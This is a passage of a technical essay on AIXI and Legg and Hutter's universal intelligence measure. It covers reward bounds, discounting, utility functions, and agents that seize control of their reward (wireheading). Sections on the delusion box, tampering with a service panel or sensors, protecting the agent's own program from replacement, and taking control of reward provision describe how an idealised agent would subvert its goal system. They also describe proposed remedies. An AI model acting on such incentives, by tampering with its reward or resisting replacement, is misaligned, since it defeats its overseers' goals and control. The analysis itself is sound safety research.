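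They prove that for an agent that maximises value, dying is equivalent to entering a state that it can never leave and that gives a reward of 0 in every step. This 0 is not part of the goal system, and it does not change when a designer shifts the other rewards. An agent that knows its environment therefore avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death if all rewards are non-negative and another action has positive value, and seeks such an action if all rewards are negative. Alexander and Hutter give the analogy of a slot machine player, who should never quit a machine that always pays between 0 and 1 dollars and should immediately quit one that always pays between −1 and 0.

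The shift can also change the best policy while every reward stays positive. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example with two actions. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives 2, but each time the agent takes it there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. With discount weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the value is 1 for always taking action 1 and 2/3 for always taking action 2.

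Lowering both rewards by 0.6, to 0.4 and 1.4, reverses the ranking of the two policies. The safe policy loses the full 0.6 and is now worth 0.4. The dangerous policy loses only 0.2 and is now worth about 0.47, because an agent that follows it is usually dead before most of the deductions apply.

For AIXI, which has to learn its environment, the effect tends to fade along the path it actually takes. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying in the next step approaches zero, even in a dangerous world, because it gathers evidence only while it is alive. But it may still assign a high chance of death to actions it has never tried, and for those actions the position of zero on the reward scale still matters.

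With Legg and Hutter's choice of rewards between 0 and 1, no future is worse for the agent than death, though surviving and earning nothing more is equally bad. This suits goals whose success accumulates, since an agent that dies keeps the success it has achieved. Giving death a reward of 0 suits the river badly once rewards can be negative. If the river stands at 0.7 and will decline to 0.2 whatever the agent does, the agent's further rewards total −0.5 if it stays alive and 0 if it dies. The agent therefore does better by dying, even though its death does nothing for the river.

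All this concerns AIXI rather than Υ. The environments in the universal intelligence measure are proper probability measures that always return an observation, so no agent ever dies in the sense of Martin and colleagues. (Lowering every reward by 1 would still ruin the measure, since an agent that had been earning nothing would then have a total of minus infinity.)

### Utility functions in place of rewards

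In a LessWrong post, Altair asked for a version of AIXI and the intelligence measure that used utility functions instead of rewards, and for a proof, if possible, that the two were equivalent. A utility function assigns a number to a whole history.

Another LessWrong post, Heinisch's *universal agents and utility functions*, makes this replacement in AIXI's formula. AIXI adds up the rewards in a possible future, whereas Heinisch's version evaluates a utility function on the entire sequence of actions and perceptions. Rewards become a special case, in which the utility of a history is the sum of its rewards. Heinisch points out that specifying a utility function is harder, because the designer has to know it in advance. A commenter raised the problem of hidden states again, because the agent has only sensory data to tell real utility from apparent utility.

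A designer can also let the utility depend on the agent's actions and the program that generates the observations. AIXI's mixture is already a weighted sum over programs, so the designer only has to replace the rewards with this utility, placed inside the sum. The utility can then depend on the lamp in the locked room, provided the designer can say how to recognise a lamp in an arbitrary program.

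Heinisch notes that rewards in the original AIXI must have upper and lower limits, because they are part of the agent's perceptions, and the set of possible perceptions is finite. A utility function need not have such limits. If the agent looks only a finite number of steps ahead, there are finitely many possible histories, so the expected utility is finite however large the individual utilities are.

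Wyeth and Hutter treat the unending case rigorously. Their environments produce only observations, and a utility function serves as the goal system, so their setting is close to the three-part one that Legg and Hutter described but did not develop. They prove that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which means that two histories have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough.

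Some ways of assigning rewards leave an agent with no best policy. Suppose that the first time the agent takes action 1, in step t, it receives a reward of 1 − 1/t, and that it never receives any other reward. Taking action 1 for the first time in step 10 earns 0.9, and waiting until step 100 earns 0.99. It is always better to wait one more step, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing, so no policy is best.

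This example satisfies the bound on total reward but needs infinitely many reward values, which Legg and Hutter rule out. A small change removes this need. If action 1 in step t earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − 1/t and otherwise nothing, the only reward values are 0 and 1, the total never exceeds 1, and waiting is still always better. A bounded total therefore keeps values finite but does not ensure that a best policy exists, so the existence of a policy with the highest Υ must be proved separately. A discount sequence does better here, because discounted sums of bounded rewards are continuous.

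Continuity also requires utility functions to be bounded. Suppose a utility function on histories had no upper limit. There are only finitely many possible first steps, so after at least one of them the utility would still have no upper limit. The same is true of every later step. Choosing such a step each time produces an infinite history in which, however many steps are fixed, the utility of the possible continuations has no upper limit, and that contradicts continuity. So every utility function that Wyeth and Hutter allow has a maximum, and dividing by the maximum puts it between 0 and 1. Altair wanted to adopt utility functions and drop the bound, but this version keeps the bound.

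A bounded reward total can express any of these utility functions in worlds that never end. After history h, let L(h) be the lowest utility that any continuation could still produce. L never falls, because each step only rules out continuations. The goal system can give each increase in L as reward, just as it rewarded the river's average cleanliness in portions as each became guaranteed. Because the utility function is continuous, L converges to the utility of the full history. The total reward is then that utility minus the starting value of L, which is the same for every policy.

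The two versions differ in worlds that may end. Wyeth and Hutter's utility function can assign any value that continuity allows to a history that stops, whereas the reward version assigns it L(h), the utility the agent had already secured. Wyeth and Hutter also question whether the missing probability in AIXI's hypotheses has much to do with death, and say they know of no strong arguments that it does. A program that stops making predictions may just be a poor predictor. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next, and valuing a policy by the worst case that this ignorance allows.

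When the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst case is a future of zeros, so treating missing probability as ignorance gives the same value as treating it as death. The two values differ in the example with the safe and the dangerous action, where the lowest possible reward is 1. The worst case after the predictions stop is then a reward of 1 per step forever, which raises the value of always taking action 2 from 2/3 to 4/3, above the safe policy's 1. Lowering every reward by 0.6 also lowers the worst case, so both policies lose exactly 0.6 and keep their order. Shifting every reward by the same amount therefore no longer changes the agent's choice, but if the missing probability really was a chance of death, the agent now chooses the policy that will probably kill it in the first step or two.

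## What happens when the agent controls its own reward

Legg and Hutter keep reward out of the agent because the framework would otherwise become "meaningless". A perfect agent with complete control over its rewards would always give itself the maximum, and they suggest the human equivalent might be taking drugs.

The argument works against an agent whose policy sets the reward directly. But pain, the argument's example of an internal reward, doesn't fit that description, and neither does drug-taking.

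### When the policy sets the reward

Suppose at each step the policy outputs an action and a number between 0 and 1, which becomes its reward. The environment still returns observations but no longer affects the reward.

A constant reward of 1 would exceed the bound on total reward, so the perfect agent gives itself 1 in step 1 and 0 in every later step. Its value is then 1, the maximum, in every environment, and its Υ is the sum of all the weights, which no agent can exceed. A program of a few lines can do this without using any observations.

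An agent that plays every game superbly but gives itself only the reward it has earned scores less than the few-line program. In the Two Coins Game with a reward of 2^(−k) for a correct guess in step k, for example, even the best guesser can expect a total of only 1/2 when the coins are fair. In general, an agent that gives itself a total of c in every environment has a Υ of c times the sum of the weights. Υ then ranks agents by how much reward they give themselves. AIXI also no longer serves its purpose, because maximising expected reward takes no learning or planning.

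A single environment in which the agent controls its own reward does no harm to the framework, which becomes meaningless only if every environment works like this. The environment from 2006 whose reward equals the agent's action, 0 or 1, becomes reward-summable if the reward in step k shrinks to 2^(−k) times the action. It is then one easy test among infinitely many, and the agent still has to discover which action gives a reward.

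### Pain, self-payment and seizure

Someone who touches a hot stove can't decide that it won't hurt. Pain is therefore external to the agent in Sutton and Barto's sense, even though it arises inside the body. Legg and Hutter are too quick to infer that if reward is internal, the agent has complete control over it.

The "meaningless" argument rules out having the policy itself output the reward. A separate goal system fully solves this problem.

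Drug-taking is an example of seizure, in which the reward comes from outside the policy but the agent can act on the world to change the reward it receives. A drug user has to obtain and take a drug that alters the process producing the reward, and can't simply choose a level of pleasure the way one chooses to raise an arm. A separate goal system doesn't prevent seizure, because in our universe the goal system is a physical object, and a capable agent may find a way to reach it.

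Suppose the Two Coins Game runs on a machine with a service panel, and an agent that opens the panel can make the machine give a reward on every toss. If the reward on toss k is 2^(−k), an agent that finds the panel early gets a total close to 1, while the best honest guesser can expect 1/2. The first agent scores higher on Υ, which is coherent because finding the panel took exploration and planning. But someone who wanted good guesses would have reason to complain. Seizing the reward is therefore a problem for anyone who wants to use an agent like AIXI for some purpose, and much less of a problem for Υ as a definition of intelligence.

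Seizing control of one's own reward is usually called wireheading. Hibbard traces the word to experiments in which rats neglected eating to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres.

### The delusion box

According to the reference page *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Ring and Orseau formally modeled the idea in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011).

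Ring and Orseau divide the environment into an inner environment and a delusion box, which is any mechanism that lets the agent alter its own inputs. Each action has two parts. One part goes to the inner environment, which returns an observation o′. The other part is a program d, which the box applies to o′, so the agent receives o = d(o′). At first d leaves the observation unchanged. The agent does not know in advance that the box exists, but it can come to believe this by exploring.

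For a reinforcement-learning agent such as AIXI, the reward is part of the observation, so the agent can program the box to replace every reward with 1. Let P be the agent's probability that there is a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects per step if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P, since it yields 1 per step if the box exists. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), which generously assumes full reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

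P > 1/(2 − r̄)

The threshold is two thirds for an agent that receives a reward of 0.5 per step by acting honestly, and about 91% for one that receives 0.9. An agent with a higher honest reward needs stronger evidence, but enough exploration can provide it.

Ring and Orseau also consider a goal-seeking agent, whose utility is 1 in the step when its observations show that the goal has been reached and 0 in all other steps. It can reach the goal only once, so its total utility never exceeds 1, which satisfies Legg and Hutter's bound. The agent still uses the box. Its weights halve with every step, so it favors reaching the goal sooner. If three faked observations would satisfy the goal and honest work would take ten steps, the box is worth at least P/8 and honest work at most 1/1,024, so the agent uses the box whenever P exceeds 1/128.

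A prediction-seeking agent, which earns utility by predicting its next observation correctly, programs the box to produce a sequence that is easy to predict. A knowledge-seeking agent, which earns more utility the more hypotheses its observations rule out, is the exception. It learns very little about the inner environment from the output of a program it wrote itself, so it does not keep using the box. Ring and Orseau present these results as statements with supporting arguments, and concede that not all of the arguments are rigorous proofs.

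Ring and Orseau find the comparison with human drug use closer for the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents than for the reinforcement-learning agent. The first two have to replace their observations, which blinds them. The reinforcement-learning agent has to change only its reward, so it can still see and reason.

Their last model also lets the environment read and overwrite the agent's program. In a simplified version, where the only alternative program is a simpleton that makes the box output 0, they argue that the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent that aims only to preserve its own program. The box guarantees full reward as long as the agent is there to program it, so the only remaining threat to that reward is being replaced. Such an agent would therefore still have reason to act after seizing control of its reward, because it would need to protect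 its program.

### Changing the rule or the input

An agent can corrupt a goal system by changing the rule that computes the reward or by feeding that rule false information. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats these as separate problems. In one of its hypothetical examples of the second, a self-driving car discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to be at its destination, so the car stops driving.

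The problem of an agent changing its reward rule has a fairly clean solution, which *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) calls current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function. The agent evaluates every plan with its current reward rule, even if the plan would change that rule. Suppose a chess agent could rewrite its rule so that every move earned 1. If it chose plans by forecasting its future rewards, it would expect a 1 for every move and make the change. With current-RF optimization, it instead forecasts future board positions and judges them by the present rule. It expects the change to lead to careless play and lost games, so it leaves the rule alone.

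Hibbard proves the related result that an agent able to rewrite itself will not change its utility function. The proof assumes geometric discounting, an agent that modifies itself only for a strict improvement, and an environment that can neither read nor write the agent's program. The last assumption holds for AIXI as defined but not for a program running on a physical computer.

None of this helps with the car and its GPS bug, because the car's present rule counts arriving as good and the receiver reports that the car has arrived.

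### Goals about the world

Replacing the reward with a utility function does not solve the problem either if the function depends only on the agent's perceptions, because faked perceptions then count as much as real ones. Hibbard proposes defining utility on the agent's learned model of the world instead, and two small worked examples show how this removes the motive for self-delusion.

The simpler case can be described using a lamp instead of the paper's abstract variables. Every four steps, the lamp is randomly set to on or off, and it keeps that state until the next reset. At each step, the agent predicts the lamp's next state and earns a reward of 1 if it is right. Once it has learned the pattern, it is always right in three steps out of four and has an even chance of being right in the fourth, so it earns 0.875 per step on average. The agent also has a delusion box, which lets it choose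 whether it sees the lamp as on or off.

If the utility function compares the bet with what the agent sees, the agent sets the box to agree with its bets and earns 1 in every step. If the function instead compares the bet with the state of the lamp in the agent's model, the agent leaves the box off because it needs accurate observations to do well. With the box on, it couldn't tell what the lamp did at the last reset, so its bets would be guesses and its average would fall to 0.5.

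This explains the result and also shows what it depends on. The agent values honest observations because the lamp is partly random. If the lamp followed a fixed schedule, the agent could learn the schedule once and never look again, and Hibbard notes that it would then place no extra value on continued observation. (It would not gain anything from the box either.)

The designer also has to describe the lamp before the agent has learned its model, and in a way that will match something in that model. Hibbard accepts that this can fail and that the method will not work in arbitrary environments, but he expects it to work in the physical world, where designers know roughly what the agent will find. This is a serious restriction for AIXI, whose hypotheses include every computable environment. The model also has to be accurate, but an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading.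 *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot itself while trying to dry its hair.

Defining utility on the state of the world does not by itself prevent wireheading, because the agent's sensors are part of the world. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, construct a utility function that depends on the world's state, including whatever the agent has done to its sensors, and is highest when the sensors always report 1. An agent with this function behaves like a wireheading reward maximiser. They also prove that the motive for self-delusion disappears if utility depends only on the rest of the state. In the chess example, utility would then depend on the position on the board, not on the condition of the camera pointed at it.

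### Learning the goal from the reward

Writing such a utility function by hand may be very hard for a goal like making people happy. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed agents that learn their utility function instead. *Value learners and wireheading*, a LessWrong post, sets out the rule. The agent begins with a probability distribution over possible utility functions. For each possible future, it asks how probable each utility function would be given the whole history of actions and observations, and how good that history would be according to each function. It then picks the action with the highest expected result:

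value of action a = Σₕ P(h | a) · Σᵤ P(u | h) · u(h)

Here h is a possible history and u is a possible utility function. Rewards, if there are any, count only as evidence about u. The history includes the agent's own actions, so the designer can write P(u | h) so that a reward provides no evidence about u if the agent rigged the button first.

The outcome then depends on that rule for evidence. The post's example is a drone that can deliver a sandwich to someone's workplace or home. Suppose the home is nearer, and the drone treats a text message saying "I'm at home" as proof that the sandwich should go there. If the drone can send that message itself, it has a reason to do so.

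Everitt and Hutter work out a case like this in numbers. They distinguish the inner reward, which a judge gives after looking at the true state, from the observed reward, which reaches the agent after any tampering. A chess agent has two actions, one leading to a neutral position and the other to a lost game, and it can also set its sensors as it pleases. It is unsure which of two utility functions is the right one:

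| | Neutral position | Lost game | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing is bad | 0 | −1 | 2/3 |
| Losing is good | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

The agent can lose on purpose and set its sensors to report a reward of 1. If it takes the report at face value, it becomes certain that losing is good, because only the "losing is good" function fits a lost game with a reward of 1. It values this outcome at 1 and the neutral position at 0, so it chooses to lose and alter its sensors. Everitt and Hutter prove that without further precautions, a value learner of this type is equivalent to an ordinary reward maximiser.

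Their remedy allows an action only if, in every state it might lead to, the rewards the agent expects to observe match those implied by its current beliefs about the goal. Throwing the game with rigged sensors fails this test, since the agent is certain of observing 1 but sees only a one-third chance that a lost game deserves 1. Losing with unaltered sensors passes, but its expected reward is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. They prove that the restriction removes the incentive to wirehead without anyone having to list which actions count as wireheading.

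A toy simulation with 20 states combined five states of the world with four sensor settings. The reward maximiser always went to a state in which the sensors reported the top reward of 3. For the restricted agent, under most choices of the simulation's parameters, every allowed action led to a state with accurate sensors.

The theorem covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, so it does not yet apply to AIXI, which interacts with its environment indefinitely. The designer also needs a prior over utility functions that agrees with the agent's reward predictions whenever the sensors report the reward accurately, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to obtain one reliably.

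### The message and what it refers to

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) later reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They consider an idealised agent that learns about its goal from its observations, and find that it can never separate a message about its goal from what the message refers to.

Suppose supervisors press a reward button whenever a river is clean. The agent could explain its rewards by the state of the river or by the button press, and every reward so far fits both explanations. To tell them apart, it could press the button itself while the river is dirty. If a reward arrives, that is evidence against the river explanation. If the supervisors have disconnected the button and no reward arrives, the agent can conclude that the reward depends on the signal further along the wire. Some version of the explanation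 that the goal is to get the reward sent will always fit the evidence, because the agent never receives a reward that nothing sent. An agent that acts on this explanation has a reason to take control of whatever sends the reward.

The paper discusses several ways to avoid the problem and raises concerns about them. The agent could care only about the near future (myopia), imitate humans, choose at random among fairly good actions instead of taking the best one (quantilization), be averse to risk, or infer its goal from human behaviour. In an essay on the technology site The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement-learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

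The main disagreement is over which agents this describes. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay published in July 2022, a month before the paper, argues against assuming that a system trained with reward will end up pursuing reward. It defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. The essay deals with model-free policy-gradient methods, in which the training algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour came before a reward and the agent does not plan with an explicit model of the world. If an agent trained this way has never touched its reward button, training has never strengthened the habit of touching it.

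None of this applies to AIXI, which maximises expected reward by definition and considers every plan, including those unlike anything it has done. But it does limit what we can infer about trained systems from AIXI's behaviour. Cohen later answered doubts of this kind on the Effective Altruism Forum, arguing that sufficiently advanced agents will probably have to test rival hypotheses about which events in the world lead to reward, because otherwise they would fail at certain tasks. If that is right, capable trained systems will resemble AIXI in the respect that matters here. The essay's definition at least suggests a test, which is to offer a system a choice between the reward and the completed task.

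### An agent that stands outside its world

AIXI can plan to seize its reward channel because the channel is part of the environment and AIXI's hypotheses cover everything a computable environment might do. But AIXI does not treat its own program as part of the environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe it as a dualist that assumes its policy stays fixed whatever happens in the environment. They compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not expect the game to change them.

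Suppose the wire carrying AIXI's reward runs past the processor that computes its actions. AIXI can work out that cutting into the wire would raise its reward. It has no hypothesis under which a slip of the knife changes how it chooses later actions, although a hypothesis in which its actions stop having any effect could stand in for some kinds of damage. So AIXI may be reckless when seizing control of its reward. Ring and Orseau's survival-minded agent, by contrast, protects its program because its planning takes into account that the environment could rewrite that program.

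An obvious repair is to let the agent treat its own actions as governed by the same laws as everything else. Wyeth and Hutter study a version of this, called joint AIXI, and find that it can fail in what they call the simplest possible environment, where the reward equals the agent's action. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's mixture assigns to the correct rewards shrinks towards zero. AIXI's own mixture does not have this problem. The failure requires actions chosen by an adversary, which joint AIXI might never choose itself. A technical correction to the mixture also restores learning in deterministic environments, including this one. But for now, AIXI has better guarantees than joint AIXI, even though it does not model the possibility of damage to itself.

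### What a bound changes

Whether a bounded total helps depends on where the bound is. Legg and Hutter make it a constraint on the goal system, and an agent that takes control of the goal system may also take control of the constraint. A machine that gives a reward of 0.01 per correct guess and stops at a total of 1 might not stop once the agent has opened the service panel. If the total then went past 1, the modified AIXI that maximises Υ would break down as described earlier.

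Now suppose the agent can't reach the bound. Seizure can gain at most the difference between 1 and the total the agent expects to earn honestly. If honest guessing would bring an expected total of 0.97, opening the panel is worth at most 0.03. The agent will act on even this small motive unless something weighs against it. Once it has collected the full 1, it has no reason left to seize the reward or guard the machine.

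Discounting puts the limit in the agent's own calculation, where AIXI cannot tamper with it. Suppose the discounting is geometric with γ = 0.99, scaled so that the weights sum to 1. If the agent spends n steps preparing to seize control of its reward, earns nothing during them, and then receives the maximum reward of 1 in every later step, the plan is worth 0.99^n of the most it could ever collect. With 99 steps of preparation, that is about 0.37, so an agent that could earn 0.5 per step honestly will not attempt seizure, while one that could earn only 0.3 will. Seizure beats honest work at 0.5 per step if the preparation takes 68 steps or fewer, and honest work at 0.9 if it takes 10 or fewer.

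These figures assume that the agent loses reward while it prepares. Suppose instead that it earns 0.5 per step for 99 steps and then comes across an open panel. Doubling its reward from step 100 onward adds about 0.18 to its value as judged from step 1. But at step 100, the weights of the remaining steps have the same proportions as the original weights had, so the agent is again comparing 0.5 per step with 1 per step for its whole future. Discounting therefore makes a seizure less attractive only while it is still in the future.

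The per-step bound does more to discourage gambles. If an attempt to seize the reward channel succeeds with probability q and otherwise leaves the agent with nothing, its expected reward is q per step, so an agent that earns 0.95 per step honestly will try only if its chance of success is above 95%. Without a per-step bound, the channel might carry a reward of a million per step, and even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of success would have an expected reward of 100 per step, far more than the honest 0.95.

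A discounting agent that has seized control of its reward still gains by making that reward more secure. If failure means getting nothing, raising the chance of keeping full reward forever from 99% to 99.9% is worth 0.009 of the maximum value. The bound keeps this gain small, but if the agent has nothing better to do with its time and resources, the gain is reason enough to use them for defence, however much that harms anyone else.

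A bound on reward does at least make it possible to satisfy the agent. An agent that is certain of receiving 1 in every step gains nothing by seizing the reward channel, whereas no amount of reward would be enough if there were no upper limit. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that developers should consider satisfying an AI system's unintended preferences when this takes few resources and doesn't make the system less useful, as long as they don't catch it behaving dangerously. Its main example is a form of reward-seeking. For an agent like AIXI, the condition about usefulness is hard to meet, since a reward of 1 in every step, whatever the agent does, gives it no reason to do the work.

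## Geometric discounting as a way to bound the total

Legg and Hutter end their reply to the objection by suggesting geometric or harmonic discounting as a simple way to bound an environment's total reward. The proof for geometric discounting takes a few lines.

Let every reward lie between 0 and 1, and multiply the reward in step k by γ^k, for a fixed γ between 0 and 1. Each discounted reward is then at most γ^k, so the discounted total is at most S = γ + γ² + γ³ + …. Multiplying S by γ removes its first term, so γS = S − γ, which gives

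S = γ/(1 − γ)

This limit is 19 for γ = 0.95 and 99 for γ = 0.99. Dividing by it brings the maximum down to 1, and the value of a policy becomes

V(π, μ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E(γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …) ≤ 1

Step k now has the weight (1 − γ)γ^(k−1), and the weights add up to 1, so the value is a weighted average of the rewards. In the two-button environment, always pressing A is worth 1 and always pressing B is worth 0.5, whatever γ is. The plain sums were both infinite, so they could not rank these policies. But if an agent presses B for a million steps before switching to A, the switch adds almost nothing to its value. With γ = 0.99, it adds less than 10^(−4,000).

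The proof depends on the per-step bound. Without it, rewards could grow faster than the weights shrink.

### Two places for the discount

Legg and Hutter's suggestion leaves open where the multiplication happens. The environment could shrink its own rewards. In the Two Coins Game with γ = 0.99, a correct guess would then earn 0.01 in step 1, 0.0099 in step 2 and about 0.0037 in step 100. This version is reward-summable, so Υ covers it without any change to the definition.

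Alternatively, the environment always gives a reward of 1 for a correct guess, and the discount is applied only when calculating the policy's value. Legg's definition of AIXI applies the discount this way. A policy that ignores its rewards, such as always guessing 1, has the same value either way.

An environment whose rewards shrink forever needs infinitely many reward values, but Legg and Hutter's 2006 report allows only finitely many. Their 2007 article no longer calls the set of rewards finite, but it still requires a finite set of perceptions, which has the same effect because every perception includes a reward. Their playground slide example, in which the rewards keep halving, also violates this restriction. Legg's thesis is less strict: it calls the set of actions finite but doesn't say the same of perceptions, and it requires only that each reward be a rational number, so that a single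 perception carries finite information.

A designer could keep the set of possible rewards finite by rounding every reward down to a multiple of one millionth. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible reward falls below a millionth after step 917, so all later rewards are zero. The agent loses at most about a thousandth of the maximum total, but it can now earn reward only in the first 917 steps of an endless interaction.

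There is also an exact solution, which Legg and Hutter do not mention. The environment gives only one reward, at a random time. At each step until then, it has a probability of 1 − γ of giving that step's reward in full and no rewards afterwards. It gives the reward at step k with probability (1 − γ)γ^(k−1), which is the weight of step k, so the expected total equals the discounted value. The total never exceeds 1, and the environment needs no new reward sizes apart from 0. But the agent only ever receives at most one reward, so it can hardly use rewards to learn what to do.

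Discounting in the value function avoids these complications. The per-step bound is the only remaining condition on rewards, so the Two Coins Game, Hutter's series of chess games and the lighthouse keeper's lamp all qualify without modification. This also answers the objection more directly than the goal system did, because a universe can give its agent a reward of 1 at every step forever without having to limit the total.

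The disadvantage of putting the discount in the value function is that somebody has to choose a single γ for all environments. If the discount is instead built into the environments' rewards, Υ includes environments with every computable γ and gives more weight to those that are simpler to describe.

### Checking whether a program respects the bound

The choice matters to anyone who wants to turn Υ into a working test. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) introduces one called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient. The test generates random programs in a tiny language called BF, uses each as an environment, and averages the agent's results.

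Legg and Veness point out that there is no way of knowing whether a program's total reward will stay within the bound. A tester can run a program for a million steps and see that it has given a total reward of 0.8 so far, but the next reward may take the total past 1. The earlier environment that gives rewards for as long as another program keeps running shows that reading the code doesn't always help either.

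The tester could enforce the bound with the cap described earlier, which stops rewards once the total reaches 1. The cap doesn't affect programs that already stay within the bound. But an environment that gives a reward of 0.5 per step would reach the cap after two steps, leaving the agent almost no time to show that it can learn.

Discounting guarantees the bound for any program whose rewards stay within a fixed interval. It also lets the tester calculate how much future rewards can still matter, since the remaining weight after n steps is γ^n. With γ = 0.99, a tester who accepts an error of 1% can stop after 459 steps. A reward-summable environment without discounting has no such stopping point, because its only reward might come at step one billion.

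Legg and Veness describe this scheme as elegant but do not use it. They wanted to study learning over long periods, and discounting gives the least weight to the later steps, when the agent has probably learnt the most. With γ = 0.99, the second half of a 1,000-step trial carries only 0.7% of the weight. They therefore chose trials of a fixed length with no discounting.

A fixed length also bounds the total. Rewards in their test lie between −100 and 100, so the total over m steps cannot exceed 100m. A fixed length can be seen as a discount sequence with weight 1 up to step m and 0 afterwards. Legg had replaced AIXI's finite lifetime with a discount sequence in his thesis, but he returned to a finite lifetime to run the test.

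### How far ahead the agent looks

Legg illustrates the effect of γ with two agents. The first earns 0.5 per step. The second explores for 90 steps, earning 0.1 per step on average, and then earns 1 per step forever. The second agent's undiscounted total catches up at step 162, when both have earned 81, and its lead then grows without limit.

With weights that add up to 1, the first agent's value is always 0.5. For the second agent, the share of the weight that falls after step 90 is γ^90, so its value is

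0.1 · (1 − γ^90) + 1 · γ^90 = 0.1 + 0.9γ^90

The two values are equal when γ^90 = 4/9, which means that γ is about 0.991.

| γ | 0.5 per step forever | 0.1 for 90 steps, then 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 0.995 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

With γ = 0.99, the agent that falls behind forever after step 162 still has the higher value. Raising γ to 0.995 corrects this for a 90-step exploration, but a 1,000-step exploration would require γ above about 0.9992. For any γ, a long enough exploration will have a lower value than not exploring, even if it leads to more total reward.

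The effective horizon expresses this limit as a number of steps and has several definitions. Legg and Hutter use 1/(1 − γ). Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, counts the steps until at most half of the remaining weight is left. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lets the reader choose how small the leftover share should be, and the last row of this table uses 1%.

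| Definition of the horizon | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the weight remains | 14 steps | 69 steps |
| 1/(1 − γ) | 20 steps | 100 steps |
| 1% of the weight remains | 90 steps | 459 steps |

Legg and Hutter write that an agent with γ = 0.95 will not plan further than about 20 steps ahead. This is only a rule of thumb, since about 36% of the discount weight lies beyond that point. But under every definition the horizon stays constant over time, so the agent looks no further ahead at step one million than at step one.

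How long this is in practice depends on the length of a step. An agent that acts once per second with γ = 0.99 puts half of its weight on the next 69 seconds. For half of the weight to fall beyond the next year, γ would have to be about 0.99999998.

### The horizon that Legg and Hutter had rejected

When they introduce their measure, Legg and Hutter reject geometric discounting because of this constant horizon. They say that for universal intelligence "a limited farsightedness is not acceptable", since for every horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. A horizon of 5 is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Yet later in the same article, they answer the objection by offering geometric discounting as a simple fix.

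The two passages are compatible if the discounting is built into each environment's rewards. One environment can then have a horizon of 20 steps and another a horizon of 20 million, and Υ includes both. The wording fits this reading, because the fix is meant to bound the rewards of an environment. But this reading conflicts with the finite set of perceptions. If the discount is in the value function instead, the finite set is not a problem, but a single γ imposes a single horizon on the whole measure. Either way, the suggestion conflicts with something else in the article.

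Legg's thesis avoids the first conflict because it does not require the set of perceptions to be finite. For the details of geometric discounting, Legg refers readers to the chapter on AIXI, where the discount is in the value function.

The single random reward described above makes the first reading workable, and on balance that reading better fits what Legg and Hutter were trying to do. But an agent in our universe still has a problem, because its goal system has to use one particular γ. That γ sets the agent's horizon, even if Υ also counts other environments with longer horizons. Our universe would be included, as a critic might want, but its distant future would count for almost nothing.

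### Weights that shrink more slowly

Legg and Hutter's other suggestion, harmonic discounting, uses the weights 1/k² and avoids the constant horizon. Hutter works with the almost identical weights 1/(k(k+1)), which are easier to add up. Each equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), so the weights from step k onwards sum to 1/k, and those from step 2k onwards sum to half of that. An agent at step k therefore has half of its remaining weight in the next k steps. Its horizon is 10 steps at step 10 and a million steps at step one million. Legg and Hutter find this appealing because people aged k years seldom plan for more than about the next k years.

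The growing horizon makes an old agent patient, but not a young one. Step 1 carries half of the weight, and the first 90 steps carry almost 99%. In Legg's example, the agent that explores for 90 steps has a value of 0.11 under these weights, about the same as with γ = 0.95. A measure that judges agents from step 1 would still penalise slow starters heavily.

Each step also has to keep the same weight as the agent approaches it. Suppose an agent divides a reward that is d steps away by (d + 1)², and has to choose between 0.5 in step 10 and 1 in step 11. In step 1, it compares 0.5/100 = 0.005 with 1/121 ≈ 0.008 and plans to wait for the larger reward. In step 10, it compares 0.5 with 1/4 and takes the smaller reward. If step k always has weight 1/k², the agent compares 0.005 with 0.008 every time and sticks to its plan. Hutter notes that weights based on delay lead to such changes of mind unless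 they are geometric.

A simple cutoff has the same defect. In the earlier example, an agent can claim a single reward of 1 − 1/t in step t. An agent that always looks one step ahead keeps putting off the claim and gets nothing, while one that discounts with γ = 0.95 claims the reward in step 5 and receives 0.8, as it planned from the start.

Hutter has also proposed giving step k the weight 2^(−K(k)). These weights add up to at most 1, for the same reason that the weights of the environments do. Up to a constant factor, they give every step at least as much weight as any computable discount sequence, so in that sense an agent using them is at least as patient as one using any computable sequence. However, no program can calculate them, and they vary erratically from step to step, which few people would want. For example, step 2^1000 gets more weight than many much earlier steps.

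### What a fixed γ assumes about preferences

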